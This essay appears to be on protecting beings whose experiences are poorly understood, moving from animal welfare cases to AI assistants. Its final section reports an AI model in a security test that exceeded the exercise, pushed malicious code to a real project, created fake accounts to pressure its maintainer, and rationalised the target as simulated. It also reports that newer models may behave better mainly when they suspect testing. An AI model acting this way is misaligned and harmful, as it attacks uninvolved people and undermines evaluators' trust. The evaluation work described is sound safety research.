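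The comparison with Hondurans is weak for animals that die as hatchlings, since most Hondurans survive childhood. A fish that dies on its first day has hardly any life of its own for sovereignty to protect. Horta also says that people would pull children out of water full of crocodiles, even if the children enjoyed swimming there. But Donaldson and Kymlicka are right that these objections don't justify destroying habitats. Even if an animal would have been better off never existing, a bulldozer can still harm it.

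Horta disagrees with Donaldson and Kymlicka less about what to do now than about what to do if research succeeds. Both sides would vaccinate wild animals against a lethal epidemic. For now, Horta would put most of the effort into research, because nobody knows how to reduce starvation or predation across an ecosystem without causing other harm. If that research succeeds, he would give a starving population both food and contraceptives, and he thinks Donaldson and Kymlicka's principles forbid this. Cormier and Rossi (2016) describe the same difficulty for anyone who gives wild animals basic rights. Protecting those rights seems to require continual intervention, which most people find absurd.

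Non-interference therefore doesn't avoid premise 1 completely. It protects animals from people, and whether that is enough depends on how their lives go without people. A protector needs at least a rough idea of this, which is easier to get than the knowledge needed to manage an ecosystem. An ecologist who knows little about a reef is less likely to harm its fish by keeping trawlers out than by altering its food web.

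This strategy can't help an octopus in an aquarium, because its keeper already controls the water, the food and the light, and it will die if she leaves it alone.

### Guardians for those who cannot speak

Beings that depend on people need someone to act for them. In 1972, the American law professor Christopher Stone published *Should Trees Have Standing?*, which proposed giving legal rights to forests, rivers and other natural objects. If a factory polluted a stream, a landowner downstream could sue for his own losses. But if he didn't bother, or accepted money to keep quiet, no one could sue on behalf of the stream. Stone thought that three things would give the stream rights of its own:

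1. Someone can bring a case in its name.
2. The court considers the damage to the stream itself, not just to its neighbours.
3. Any compensation goes towards the stream's benefit.

A court would appoint a guardian for a stream, as it does for a person who can no longer manage her own affairs. An environmental group that believed the stream was in danger could apply for the role. The guardian might have a right to inspect the stream, and any damages awarded would go into a trust fund for restoring it.

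One objection is that nobody knows what a stream or a forest wants. Stone replied that people can see when a lawn needs water, because the grass turns dry and yellow. He thought that a guardian could be more confident that pines threatened by smog need cleaner air than directors can be that "the company" wants to pay a dividend. This is a good reply for pines, but it doesn't refute premise 1, because the guardian still has to tell what is good and bad for the trees. She can do so because trees have a good of their own that botanists can study, so Stone's proposal challenges premise 2 instead.

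It is harder to say what is good for a river. New Zealand's Te Awa Tupua (Whanganui River Claims Settlement) Act 2017 addresses this partly by listing what the river's representatives must value. The Act settled a dispute over the river that Whanganui Māori had pursued since the nineteenth century. They regard the river as an ancestor and have a saying, "I am the river and the river is me." The Act recognises the river, from the mountains to the sea, as a living whole and a legal person called Te Awa Tupua.

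Two people speak for the river through a shared office called Te Pou Tupua. The *iwi* (Māori tribes) with interests in the river nominate one, and the government nominates the other. They must act in the river's interests and follow four values set out in the Act, which describe the river as a source of physical and spiritual sustenance, among other things. A small advisory group supports them, and a larger group that includes iwi, local councils and river users draws up a strategy for the river's health. The Act left existing private rights in place, so a hydroelectric scheme can keep diverting water from the headwaters.

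### Checking the guardian

A guardian can neglect a ward or profit from it. If an old man's guardian sells the man's house cheaply to a friend, the man or his daughter may complain. A river cannot complain, so other people have to notice that something is wrong.

Splitting the appointment helps a little because the river's two representatives answer to different nominators, so each has some reason to watch the other. But both might accept a bad bargain that suited the iwi and the government. Under Stone's proposal, a rival group could also check a lazy guardian by asking the court to let it take over. The rival can have its own agenda too, though, and someone has to pay for the case.

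Independent measurements are probably more useful. Scientists who don't work for the guardian could publish the river's flow, clarity and eel count every year. As with the sedated animals that looked calm, the measurements could improve without the river improving. A guardian could, for example, release farmed eels just before the count.

Animals can reveal some problems with their conditions by resisting or leaving. Donaldson and Kymlicka cite the historian Jason Hribal, who documented escapes, attacks and refusals to work by animals in zoos, circuses and laboratories. If an octopus can move between two connected tanks and abandons one, its keeper has a reason to inspect that tank, even if she doesn't yet know what is wrong with it.

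Most of these checks are better at catching a dishonest guardian than an honest one who misunderstands the ward. If everyone involved believed that octopuses were lonely, no reviewer would object when a keeper bought an octopus a companion. The octopus might object by moving away, if it had somewhere to go.

### Measuring options

The second tank was useful because it gave the octopus another option. In 2005, the computer scientists Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed *empowerment* as a measure of how much control an agent has. An agent's empowerment is the greatest amount of information its actions can carry about later states of the world.

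Suppose an animal can walk to any of four sites, and an observer who knows nothing about its plans considers all four equally likely. Once she sees which path it takes, she knows where it will end up. Narrowing four equally likely possibilities to one takes two bits of information, so the animal's empowerment is two bits. If a fence makes every path lead to the same site, she learns nothing about where the animal will end up from the path it chooses, and its empowerment is zero.

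Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, object that this measure isn't clearly about being able to get what one wants. They propose a different one for AI systems that assist people. For each goal a person might have, the system estimates the probability *p* that she would attain it if she had it. Her power, in bits, is

power = log₂(*p*₁² + *p*₂² + … + *p*ₖ²),

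where *k* is the number of possible goals. The full version also counts a goal for less if it takes longer to reach. Ignoring that discount, the formula gives these results for the animal and its four sites:

| What the animal can reach | Sum of squares | Power |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Four sites, each for certain | 4 | 2 bits |
| Two sites, each for certain | 2 | 1 bit |
| Four sites, each half the time | 4 × ¼ = 1 | 0 bits |
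| Four sites, each a quarter of the time, whatever it tries to do | 4 × ¹⁄₁₆ = ¼ | −2 bits |

Squaring the probabilities rewards reliability. Without squaring, four sites that the animal reaches half the time would be worth as much as two it always reaches. Any power greater than one would have this effect, but Heitzig and Potham prefer two because it makes the first row, where the animal decides everything, a mirror image of the last, where everything is left to chance.

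A protector can use the formula without knowing what the animal wants, because it covers every goal on the list. For the same reason, she can't use it to find out which site has the water. If she fences off one site, the animal's power falls from 2 bits to log₂3, or about 1.58 bits, whether that site was dry or had the only waterhole.

Heitzig and Potham partly solve this by considering power over time. An animal that dies of thirst can't reach anything later, so a protector who foresaw its death would keep the waterhole open. But to foresee the death, she has to know that the animal needs water, which is the kind of knowledge premise 1 requires. Pain is a harder problem. An injury that hurts constantly but doesn't slow the animal down has no effect on the animal's power. A painkiller that made the animal drowsy would reduce its power, so a protector who cared only about power would withhold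 it.

The protector also needs a model of how the being behaves when it has a given goal. A keeper who doesn't know that octopuses can open jars will wrongly assume that a crab in a jar is out of an octopus's reach. She can learn much of this predictive knowledge by watching, but the model also has to cover goals the octopus may never have had while anyone was watching. The result also depends on which goals she counts. If she lists ten corners of one den as separate goals, she will greatly overestimate how much power the den gives the octopus. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge this problem and suggest treating every possible state of the world as a goal, which makes the choice less arbitrary.

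### Helping without knowing the goal

Their paper is theoretical, but other researchers had already trained software assistants to increase someone's empowerment. In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) trained an assistant to predict later states of a simulated world, both with and without information about what the simulated human had just done. When that information improved the prediction a lot, the human's action had made a large difference. They rewarded the assistant for making such differences larger, and it never tried to work out what the human wanted.

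In one test, the human had to cross a grid to a goal while the assistant moved obstacles. With two obstacles, the new method eventually did about as well as an earlier one based on empowerment. With more obstacles, it did much better. In another test, based on the cooking game *Overcooked*, the human was a program trained to imitate people. In a cramped kitchen, the pair scored 91 with the new assistant, 39 with one that tried to infer what the human wanted, and 69 with one that acted at random. The assistant that inferred goals did worse than the random one, so the new method's lead over it may be partly due to how poorly it performed.

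Myers and colleagues also proved that, under certain assumptions, increasing empowerment guarantees some level of average success across the goals a person might have. One assumption is that these goals are spread evenly over all possible states of the world. A thirsty animal's goals are concentrated on states where it gets water, so a guarantee about the average doesn't ensure that it will drink.

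Later work applied the idea to programming. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025), a coding assistant learned to write the predictable parts of a program and leave the design decisions to the programmer. This division of labour seems sensible when the programmer knows what she wants and can write the rest herself.

### Bystanders

Giving one being more options can take them away from another. If a cat's owner installs a cat flap, the cat can go into the garden, but the birds that fed there may no longer be able to.

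Yang, Cakmak and colleagues studied this in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025), using three simulated agents on a grid of 25 squares with walls and boxes. A user and a bystander each walked towards a goal, and a new goal appeared whenever one of them arrived. The third agent, an assistant, served only the user. The researchers trained some assistants to increase the user's empowerment and others to infer her goal and help her reach it. They also varied the assistant's abilities, with 100 randomly generated layouts for each set.

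The bystander counted as disempowered if its actions carried less information about what happened next than they did with an assistant that acted at random. The table shows the percentage of layouts where the bystander was disempowered.

| What the assistant could do | Trained to increase the user's empowerment | Trained to infer the user's goal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
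| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box on the grid | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

Assistants trained to increase empowerment disempowered the bystander in 27% to 56% of layouts, while those that inferred the user's goal did so in up to 96%. The paper counts any loss of empowerment, however small, so some of the cases in the lower range may not matter much. The 96% is harder to dismiss. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistants treated the bystander's movements as interference and froze it to keep it out of the way. The other assistants had less to gain by freezing it, because their calculation of the user's empowerment already assumed that the bystander wandered at random.

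No assistant received a reward for hurting the bystander, but some blocked its path or stood on its goal. In one layout, the bystander started trapped in a corner behind a box, and the assistant left the box there because the user never needed that corner.

The researchers then tried rewarding the assistant for the sum of both agents' empowerment. They tested this in 106 layouts where an assistant serving only the user had disempowered the bystander. The bystander's empowerment increased in 52% of them and did not change significantly in the rest, but the user reached fewer goals. Yang and colleagues point out that weighting the two agents equally was an arbitrary choice.

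Heitzig and Potham's formula for combining people's power gives more weight to those who have the least. At one setting, if four people have one bit of power each, no gain to three of them can justify taking the fourth person's last bit. That would protect a trapped bystander well if the bystander were included. The formula counts only humans, so it would do nothing for the birds in the garden. Someone has to decide whose options matter before applying the formula, because it can't be used to make that decision.

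### When more options are worse

Too many options can make even a competent adult less able to get what she wants. Heitzig and Potham show that if a person sometimes chooses badly, adding items to a menu eventually reduces her power, because she becomes too unlikely to get the one she wants. Under their measure, a short menu is best for someone who makes frequent mistakes.

A parent who closes a stair gate takes away an option that an infant is better off without. This reduces what she can do today but may preserve what she can do for the rest of her life. The long-term version of the measure favours the gate, as long as the parent knows that falling downstairs can injure her. The measure is less useful for decisions about upbringing. The philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that children have a right to an "open future", but parents can't keep every future open. A girl who practises the violin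 for four hours a day gives up other skills she might have developed, but never practising anything would also rule out some futures.

Heitzig and Potham's formula can handle some cases of addiction, which looks like a clear counterexample to preserving options. Suppose an alcoholic could spend the evening in four different ways and, with no alcohol in the house, would manage any of them. Her power is then 2 bits. A bottle of whisky adds a fifth goal, drinking, which she is certain to attain, but half the time she now drinks even when she had planned something else. The squares of her probabilities of success sum to 4 × ¼ + 1 = 2, so her power falls to 1 bit, and pouring the whisky away would bring it back to 2.

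That answer depends entirely on the model of her behaviour. If an assistant wrongly modelled a man who enjoys a glass of whisky as an alcoholic, it would calculate that emptying his cupboard made him more powerful. His protests might not reveal the mistake, because an alcoholic might protest too. One way to tell them apart is to ask what each of them values. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which studies conversations with AI assistants, ties empowerment to acting on one's own values, which each person has to discover for herself. By that definition, a woman who wants to stop drinking isn't disempowered when she asks a friend to take the bottle away. This is a better account of addiction, but it is hard to apply to infants, who can't yet say what they value, or to octopuses, which will never be able to.

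Donaldson and Kymlicka accept overriding someone's wishes when the restraint is temporary and leaves the person able to live their own life afterwards. Their examples include holding a drunk person back from a cliff and vaccinating a frightened child. A stair gate for a toddler also meets these conditions, but it would no longer do so if the parent still kept it locked when the child was ten.

Some beings give up options as part of living well. Myers and colleagues mention that a couple who have a child can travel to fewer places on holiday, and that an assistant shouldn't discourage them from having one. A female octopus with eggs gives up far more when she shuts herself in her den and stops hunting. A keeper who wanted only to preserve the octopus's options would clear the entrance. The keeper has to know that octopuses brood this way to know that the entrance should be left alone.

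## How humans have protected and failed beings they did not understand

If the information argument is right, people should reliably protect only those beings whose experiences they can model. History provides a test, because humans have held power over many beings they understood poorly. A case counts directly against the argument only if people had little idea what a being's life felt like and protected it anyway. Cases where people understood a being and still harmed it are compatible with the argument, since a defender can accept that comprehension isn't enough to ensure protection.

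### Surgery on newborns

Until the late 1980s, surgeons often operated on newborn babies with little or no anaesthesia. One common operation on premature babies closes the ductus arteriosus, a blood vessel near the heart that should shut by itself after birth. According to *Pediatric Perioperative Stress Responses and Anesthesia*, a medical review, 77% of newborns having this operation received only a muscle relaxant, or a muscle relaxant with nitrous oxide, a weak anaesthetic. Muscle relaxants paralyse a patient without dulling pain, so they also hid the usual signs of pain, such as crying and pulling away.

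In a 1987 article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Anand and Hickey summarised doctors' reasons for doubting that newborns felt pain as adults do. Early studies had concluded that newborns' reactions to painful stimuli didn't involve the cortex, the outer part of the brain, and that newborns didn't perceive pain. Doctors also thought that babies might not remember pain and so couldn't interpret it as adults do. Some also argued that a high pain threshold would protect a baby during birth.

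Doctors also feared the drugs. *Fetal Pain*, a 2026 review, says that many clinicians justified withholding pain relief by citing the risks of opiates, not evidence that newborns felt nothing. It is hard to know whether the fear or the belief that newborns felt no pain came first, because a doctor who already thinks a drug is dangerous has a motive to believe that the patient doesn't need it.

Kanwaljeet Anand, then a doctoral student at Oxford, and his colleagues tested the practice in *Randomised trial of fentanyl anaesthesia in preterm babies undergoing surgery* (1987). Sixteen premature babies were having the ductus operation. All of them received nitrous oxide and a paralysing drug, and eight, chosen at random, also received fentanyl, a strong opiate. The researchers then compared the two groups:

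- Babies without fentanyl had much larger rises in adrenaline and other stress hormones, and in blood sugar and lactate.
- On the second and third days after surgery, their urine contained more of a substance that muscles release as they break down.
- They had circulatory and metabolic complications that the fentanyl group did not.

Sixteen babies is a small sample, but Anand's thesis, *Metabolic and endocrine effects of surgery and anaesthesia* (1985), also reports two other trials with similar results. One involved 36 newborns who had general surgery with or without halothane, an anaesthetic gas. The other involved 13 who had heart surgery with or without high doses of fentanyl. In both trials, the babies with better anaesthesia had weaker stress responses and were more stable afterwards.

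Stress hormones don't prove that a baby feels pain, for the same reasons that cortisol doesn't prove that a mink feels frustrated. But the trial gave surgeons a reason to use fentanyl that didn't depend on what babies feel. Even a surgeon who was sure that newborns felt nothing would want to avoid the complications.

According to the *Kanwaljeet S. Anand Oral History* (Bernard Becker Medical Library, 2019), Anand's peers were lukewarm at first, and newspapers then accused the doctors of disgraceful behaviour before printing apologies. Parents also put pressure on the profession, and *To know where we came from* (Andersen, 2020) credits Jill Lawson, whose premature son Jeffrey died after heart surgery without anaesthesia, with helping to change practice. In 1987, the American Academy of Pediatrics stated that doctors could now give newborns anaesthesia safely.

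The surgeons had once been babies themselves and knew what a cut feels like. Few protectors have had so much in common with those in their care, but this didn't help the babies while the surgeons believed they felt no pain. Likeness was also no help to Kate Bainbridge, whose carers presumed she was unconscious. Nurses were less sure that babies felt nothing. National Geographic's *Why its so hard to treat pain in infants* describes how, in the early 1980s, some of them asked the Canadian researcher Celeste Johnston for a way to measure infants' pain. In 1986 she was among the first to publish evidence that babies' heart rates and oxygen levels changed during painful procedures.

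### The tickled loris

In 2009 a Russian pet owner uploaded a video of someone tickling Sonya, a pygmy slow loris, on a bed in a bright room. Slow lorises are small nocturnal primates from Asia with a venomous bite. Sonya raises her arms, and many viewers thought she was asking for more.

For *Tickled to Death* (2013), Nekaris, Campbell and colleagues read all 12,411 comments on the most popular copy of a video of a loris being tickled. That copy had more than nine million views. About 23% of the comments described the loris as cute or funny, and 11% came from people who wanted one. One viewer wrote that "when she stops tickling he looks SO sad!"

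Sonya probably raised her arms in defence when she was tickled. Fitzpatrick, Ligabue-Braun and Nekaris (2023), in *Slowly Making Sense*, explain that a threatened slow loris may lift its arms and clasp them above its head. This lets it quickly take an oily secretion from a gland in its upper arm into its mouth, where the secretion mixes with saliva to make venom. *Evaluating the Use of Chemical Weapons for Capturing Prey*, a 2024 study of captive lorises, reports this posture only when vets caught the animals for inspection. Nobody examined Sonya during the tickling, so this interpretation rests on what the posture means in other lorises.

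In *Is Tickling Torture?*, Nekaris, Musing and colleagues (2016) checked 100 videos of pet lorises for five conditions that are bad for the animals, such as daylight and isolation from other lorises. Every video showed at least one, and 31% showed all five. Signs of stress or illness appeared in 53%, and these videos tended to get more likes. This correlation suggests that many viewers didn't recognise the stress, but it doesn't prove that they liked the videos because of it.

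Demand for pet lorises has harmed the animals. Traders often clip their front teeth, usually without anaesthetic, to make them safe to handle. Of 180 lorises that a rescue centre in Indonesia took in between 2008 and 2011, 64% had lost teeth this way and 34% died despite intensive veterinary care.

Viewers learned what happens to lorises because someone told them, without finding a better way to imagine being a loris. In the early months, about a quarter of commenters wanted one, but in most months the figure was around 10%, and it fell again after a BBC documentary about the trade in January 2012. Comments about tooth-pulling became more common over the same period.

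### Whales

People killed about 2.9 million whales in the twentieth century, according to Statista's *Whaling no end in sight*, which uses figures from the International Whaling Commission. The commission began in 1946 as a body that set rules for whaling nations. On 23 July 1982 its members voted to stop commercial whaling. The motion passed by 25 to 7, with five abstentions, just over the three-quarters majority it needed.

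The International Whaling Commission's *Amendments to the Schedule of the International Convention* sets the commercial catch limit for every whale stock at zero from the 1985/86 season and requires an assessment of the effects by 1990. A sailor could follow the rule by knowing which animals are whales, without knowing anything about their inner lives.

Recorded kills of all kinds fell from 6,718 in 1986 to 1,213 in 2023. Several populations have grown a great deal:

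| Population | Low point | Later estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Humpbacks off eastern Australia | Just over 100 (1963) | 50,000 |
| Humpbacks in the western South Atlantic | Under 1,000 | Nearly 25,000 |
| Antarctic blue whales | A few hundred | More than 2,000 |
| North Atlantic right whales | 358 (2020) | 382 (2026) |

The moratorium did not cause all of this recovery. WWF's *International commercial whaling ban at 40* (2026) notes that an earlier ban protected humpbacks from 1963, so the Australian recovery began two decades before the vote. The blue whales are still at about 1% of their original number, which IFAW's *Commercial Whaling Opposition* puts at 250,000. The South Atlantic figures come from the World Economic Forum's *This is how humans have affected whale populations over the years* (2019).

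Banning hunting has not been enough to protect North Atlantic right whales. Hardly anyone has hunted them for decades, but they collide with ships and get tangled in fishing gear. *Rare North Atlantic right whale population drops* (Jamaica Gleaner, 2026) reports that the latest count is about 2% lower than the year before. Slowing ships and changing fishing gear affects whole industries, whereas banning harpoons affected a few companies. In 2022 the United States Congress postponed new federal limits on lobster gear until the end of 2028.

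Protecting whales from hunting required relatively little sacrifice from most of the countries that voted for it. EBSCO's *International Whaling Ban Goes into Effect* records that of the eight nations that still had whaling industries in 1982, all except Spain voted against the ban. Mongabay's *Global moratorium on whaling a defining moment turns 40* (2026) adds that whaling was already in decline by the 1970s because so few whales were left, and that some fleets had stopped. Norway, Iceland and Japan still hunt commercially, but the ban has lasted. Kessler (2026), in *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling*, reports that a resolution to revive the industry failed at the commission's latest meeting after its sponsors withdrew it on the last day.

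The protection of whales is a good counterexample to premise 3 of the information argument, because nobody had to model a whale's experiences to know that a harpoon is bad for it. But the harm was unusually obvious, and the main measure of success is the number of whales, which can grow while many of them live badly.

Whales are a weaker counterexample to premise A of the motive argument, which says that regard requires feeling with the other being. In 1970 the biologist Roger Payne released an album of humpback song, which campaigners used to win support. People who heard it may have imagined a mind like their own, sad or lonely or musical. If so, they were moved by something like affective empathy, perhaps with feelings that no whale has. Empathy favours beings that seem similar to us, so it would then have helped whales only because their song happened to remind people of themselves. No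 comparable movement has formed to save tuna, which do not sing.

### Turtle hatchlings

Sea turtle hatchlings usually emerge from the sand at night and crawl towards the brightest part of the low horizon, which on a dark beach is the sea. Where people have built on the shore, the brightest part may be a car park. Hatchlings that crawl inland die of exhaustion or dehydration, are eaten by crabs or birds, or are hit by cars. In 1963 the biologist Robert McFarlane reported that road lighting in Florida was leading loggerhead hatchlings the wrong way.

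Biologists discovered by following tracks in the sand that artificial lights draw sea turtle hatchlings away from the water. In the morning, anyone can see whether the trails from a nest lead to the water or to a hotel. Researchers then let hatchlings choose between lights of different colours and found that blue and green attract them much more than amber and red. Imagination would have been a poor guide to the problem, because a street lamp makes a beach feel safer to most people.

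In 1993, Florida published model rules on beach lighting for local governments to adopt to protect sea turtle hatchlings. The state's wildlife agency now recommends lamps that are low, shielded from the beach and amber or red. During the nesting season, surveyors walk the beaches at dawn and report nests whose hatchlings went the wrong way, so officials can find the lamp that drew them. Officials can do this without knowing what amber light looks like to a turtle, or whether turtles experience it at all.

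The rules only work where people follow them, and the glow of a distant city can still mislead hatchlings on a beach where every lamp complies. Their effect on turtle numbers is also hard to judge, since bans on hunting turtles and escape hatches in shrimp nets have helped too. But the hatchlings' tracks are direct evidence about the danger the rules address. If an owner replaces a lamp and the next nest's tracks run straight to the sea, the change has probably worked.

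### Pigs and hens

People slaughter around 1.5 billion pigs a year and keep about 8 billion laying hens. Many pregnant sows live in stalls about 60 centimetres wide and two metres long, where they can't turn round. They often bite the bars or chew on nothing for hours. A caged hen that is about to lay will work hard to reach a nest. People don't know what it is like to be a hen, but the evidence that a bare cage is bad for her is about as strong as the evidence that anything is bad for an animal.

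Governments have long had this sort of advice. In 1965 a British committee under the zoologist Rogers Brambell concluded that a farm animal should at least have room to turn round, groom itself, get up, lie down and stretch its limbs. In 2022 and 2023 the European Food Safety Authority, which advises the European Union, recommended keeping sows out of stalls and hens out of cages.

The law has moved slowly:

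- Britain banned sow stalls in 1999. Since 2013 the EU has allowed them only in the first four weeks of pregnancy and the last week before birth.
- The EU banned bare cages for hens in 2012 but still allowed larger ones with a perch and a nest. Each hen must have 750 square centimetres, slightly more than a sheet of A4 paper.
- The United States has no federal law on how much space farmers must give pigs or hens. Californians voted in 2018 to ban the sale of pork and eggs from closely confined animals, and the Supreme Court upheld the law in 2023.
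- The European Commission promised in 2021 to propose an end to cages by 2023, after 1.4 million people signed a petition, and missed its deadline.

Ignorance can't explain the failure to protect farm animals, because lawmakers have recognized these animals as sentient. The EU's treaty has described animals as sentient beings since 2009. When Parliament passed Britain's sentience law, which covers pigs and hens, British farmers could still confine a sow in a farrowing crate, a stall for giving birth and nursing. In December 2025 the British government said it wanted to move away from those crates and from cages for hens.

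Money explains much more. A 2015 study backed by the American egg industry found that eggs from a cage-free barn cost about 36% more to produce than eggs from ordinary cages. A farmer who pays that extra cost may lose customers to competitors who still use cages.

### What separated success from failure

| Case | What people knew of its feelings | Result | Did anyone measure outcomes? | Who could object? | Cost of protection |
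| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Newborns before 1987 | Wrongly thought to feel little | Harmed | Rarely | Parents, if anyone told them | Some risk from drugs |
| Pet lorises | Took fear for pleasure | Harmed | Not at first | Conservationists | Almost none |
| Hunted whales | Very little | Mostly protected | Yes, by counting | Other governments | Low for most countries |
| Right whales | Very little | Still in danger | Yes, every year | Conservationists | High |
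| Turtle hatchlings | Very little | Partly protected | Yes, from tracks | Residents and officials | Low |
| Farmed pigs and hens | A good deal | Harmed | Yes | Campaigners | High |

These few cases were chosen because they differ, so they can't show how often each pattern occurs. They also leave out any being that people harmed without ever realizing it. Shared biology also made the successes easier. Anand could try fentanyl because adults had already reported that it relieves pain, and a harpoon or a car would kill a human too. People might find it much harder to guess what would harm a being with a very different body.

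Within those limits, how well people understand a being is a poor predictor of whether they protect it. The surgeons had the most in common with the beings in their care, and farmers and governments have better evidence about hens than anyone had about whales in 1982. Four other factors seem to matter more.

Measuring outcomes is one way to protect beings that people don't understand. Anand's blood tests and the tracks on the beach revealed harms that people had overlooked, and could show whether a remedy worked. But scientists count right whales every year, and the whales are still in danger. A total ban on a harm can also work when the measurements are badly wrong, because it doesn't depend on an accurate count. In 1989 the whaling commission's scientists estimated that only 453 blue whales were left in the Antarctic, where recent estimates had been 6,000 to 11,000, according to the Los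 Angeles Times' *Grim Report Notes Severely Depleted Whale Populations*. Killing blue whales had been banned since the 1960s. If the commission had instead let hunters kill 5% of the earlier estimates each year, they could have killed most of the remaining whales in a year or two.

It also helps if someone can object on the being's behalf. Governments with no whaling industry could outvote those that had one. In 1995 two Florida residents sued Volusia County over cars and lights on its beaches, naming the loggerhead turtle as a co-plaintiff, and in 1998 a federal appeals court let the lighting claim go ahead. Christopher Stone had proposed something similar for streams. But representatives can object only to what they know about. Newborns had the best representatives of all, since parents usually love their child and have a legal right to refuse an operation. Yet Jill Lawson learned how surgeons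 had treated her son only after he died, and a paralysed baby can't show distress by crying or moving.

Cost matches the outcomes in the table better than the other factors do. The whaling ban and the turtle lamps were cheap for most of the people who had to accept them, while cage-free farming and safer fishing are not. The loris is an exception, since viewers would have lost nothing by not sharing the video. Britain's ban on sow stalls is an exception in the other direction, since it went ahead although it raised farmers' costs, and some shoppers then bought cheaper pork from countries that still used the stalls. Low cost makes protection easier to sustain, but it doesn't help a being if nobody has noticed the harm.

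The last factor is whether people's beliefs suit them. It suited surgeons in a hurry to think that babies felt little, and viewers to think that the loris was having fun. In a 2012 experiment by the psychologist Brock Bastian and colleagues, people who expected to eat beef or lamb in a few minutes credited cows and sheep with less of a mind than people who expected to eat fruit did. The groups differed only in what they were about to eat, so their interests seem to have shaped their beliefs.

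People can harm other beings without holding a belief that excuses it. In a 2023 survey for the European Commission, 84% of people in the EU said their country should protect farmed animals better, but most of them presumably still bought conventionally farmed pork.

The older doctors' belief that opiates can be dangerous for newborns was convenient, but it was also partly true. Newborns in intensive care have about ten painful procedures a day and receive specific pain relief less than a quarter of the time, according to *A blinded randomised placebo-controlled trial investigating the efficacy of morphine analgesia*, the plan for a British trial. When Caroline Hartley and colleagues ran that trial, they stopped it after 31 babies because morphine was causing breathing problems and seemed unlikely to relieve the pain. The older doctors' mistake was to operate for decades without checking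 whether withholding opiates did more harm than giving them.

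## An AI's regard for humans

Humans have been the protectors in nearly every case so far. If AI systems become much more capable than people, humans could end up in the octopus's position, with their lives depending largely on what an AI does. The information argument implies that the AI couldn't tell what was good or bad for people, and the motive argument implies that it would have no regard for them.

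### What people can say

The information argument is weakest here because people can describe their experiences. They have written about grief, childbirth, boredom at work and what chemotherapy does to the taste of food. An AI trained on this writing has far more information about people's inner lives than any octopus keeper has about an octopus's. It can also ask a person how she is, and she can correct its mistakes.

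Such an AI would resemble the second Mary, who had never felt pain but could run a burns ward because her patients told her what hurt. When the questions are well structured, computer systems can already predict patients' choices about as well as relatives do. Predictive knowledge therefore seems to be enough for an AI to tell what would help or harm most adults in familiar situations.

An AI can't learn everything about people's inner lives from what they say. Babies and some people with dementia or brain injuries can't talk. People also hide things, and they often misjudge how they would feel in a situation they have never been in. If AI changes the world quickly, many situations will be new to everyone, so an AI will have no accounts of them to learn from.

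A capable AI can also change what people say about their welfare. Just as a keeper can sedate an animal to make it look calm, an AI that a company rewards for satisfied customers can flatter people until they say they are satisfied. People's reports can be manipulated like other welfare indicators, and an AI protecting people would spend all day talking to those whose reports it relied on.

An AI may also lack any experience of pain, which almost every human keeper has. Véliz thinks the fact that a woman is hurt couldn't be such an agent's reason for helping her, while Semler thinks the agent could learn enough from other people's accounts. Nobody knows whether current systems feel anything. Language models learn from text in which people describe their pain, so they can produce similar descriptions whether or not they feel any, whereas an injured octopus that seeks out an anaesthetic isn't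 copying anything it has read. Birch calls this problem with language models the "gaming problem" in *The Edge of Sentience*, and it makes many of the tests that scientists use on animals unreliable for these systems.

### Knowing that an attack would harm someone

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had left internet access on, and the model's usual safeguards against hacking were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into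 accepting it. The attempt caused no real-world harm, according to AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026).

Mythos 5 had described the maintainer as a simulated character, so there may be an innocent explanation: it attacked the maintainer only because it thought no real person was involved. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They took the model's summary of its own work and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. They then had the model continue from the edited summary in a simulation where it couldn't affect anyone. In separate runs, they gave it the same summary and asked it directly about the maintainer.

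With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise, but it didn't attack less often. Even with all 16 additions, it attacked in every run. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 runs.

The model could therefore give the right answer about harm and still ignore it when acting. Its reasons for calling the maintainer simulated were also often poor. For example, it noticed that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant and inferred that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers use such assistants. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid justification, and all the ones they found supported the conclusion that the maintainer wasn't real. They call this a form of "motivated reasoning". Similarly, people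 who were about to eat beef attributed less of a mind to cows. Järviniemi's team suspects that training models to complete tasks causes the model's motivated reasoning, but they didn't have enough information about the training to check.

They also ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises, each offering a chance to attack someone unconnected with the task. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main reason it gave in its written reasoning when it didn't.

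| Model | Developer | Tried to deliver an attack | Main reason when it didn't |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% | Practical obstacles |
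| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |

A low rate doesn't always mean a model is safe. GPT-5.5 never delivered an attack, mostly because it expected one to fail, so a more capable model with the same tendencies might attack.

Anthropic's models released after Mythos 5 attacked much less, but they also recognised much more often that they were being tested. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs. The newer models may have improved, or they may just behave better when they suspect a test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about which explanation is correct.

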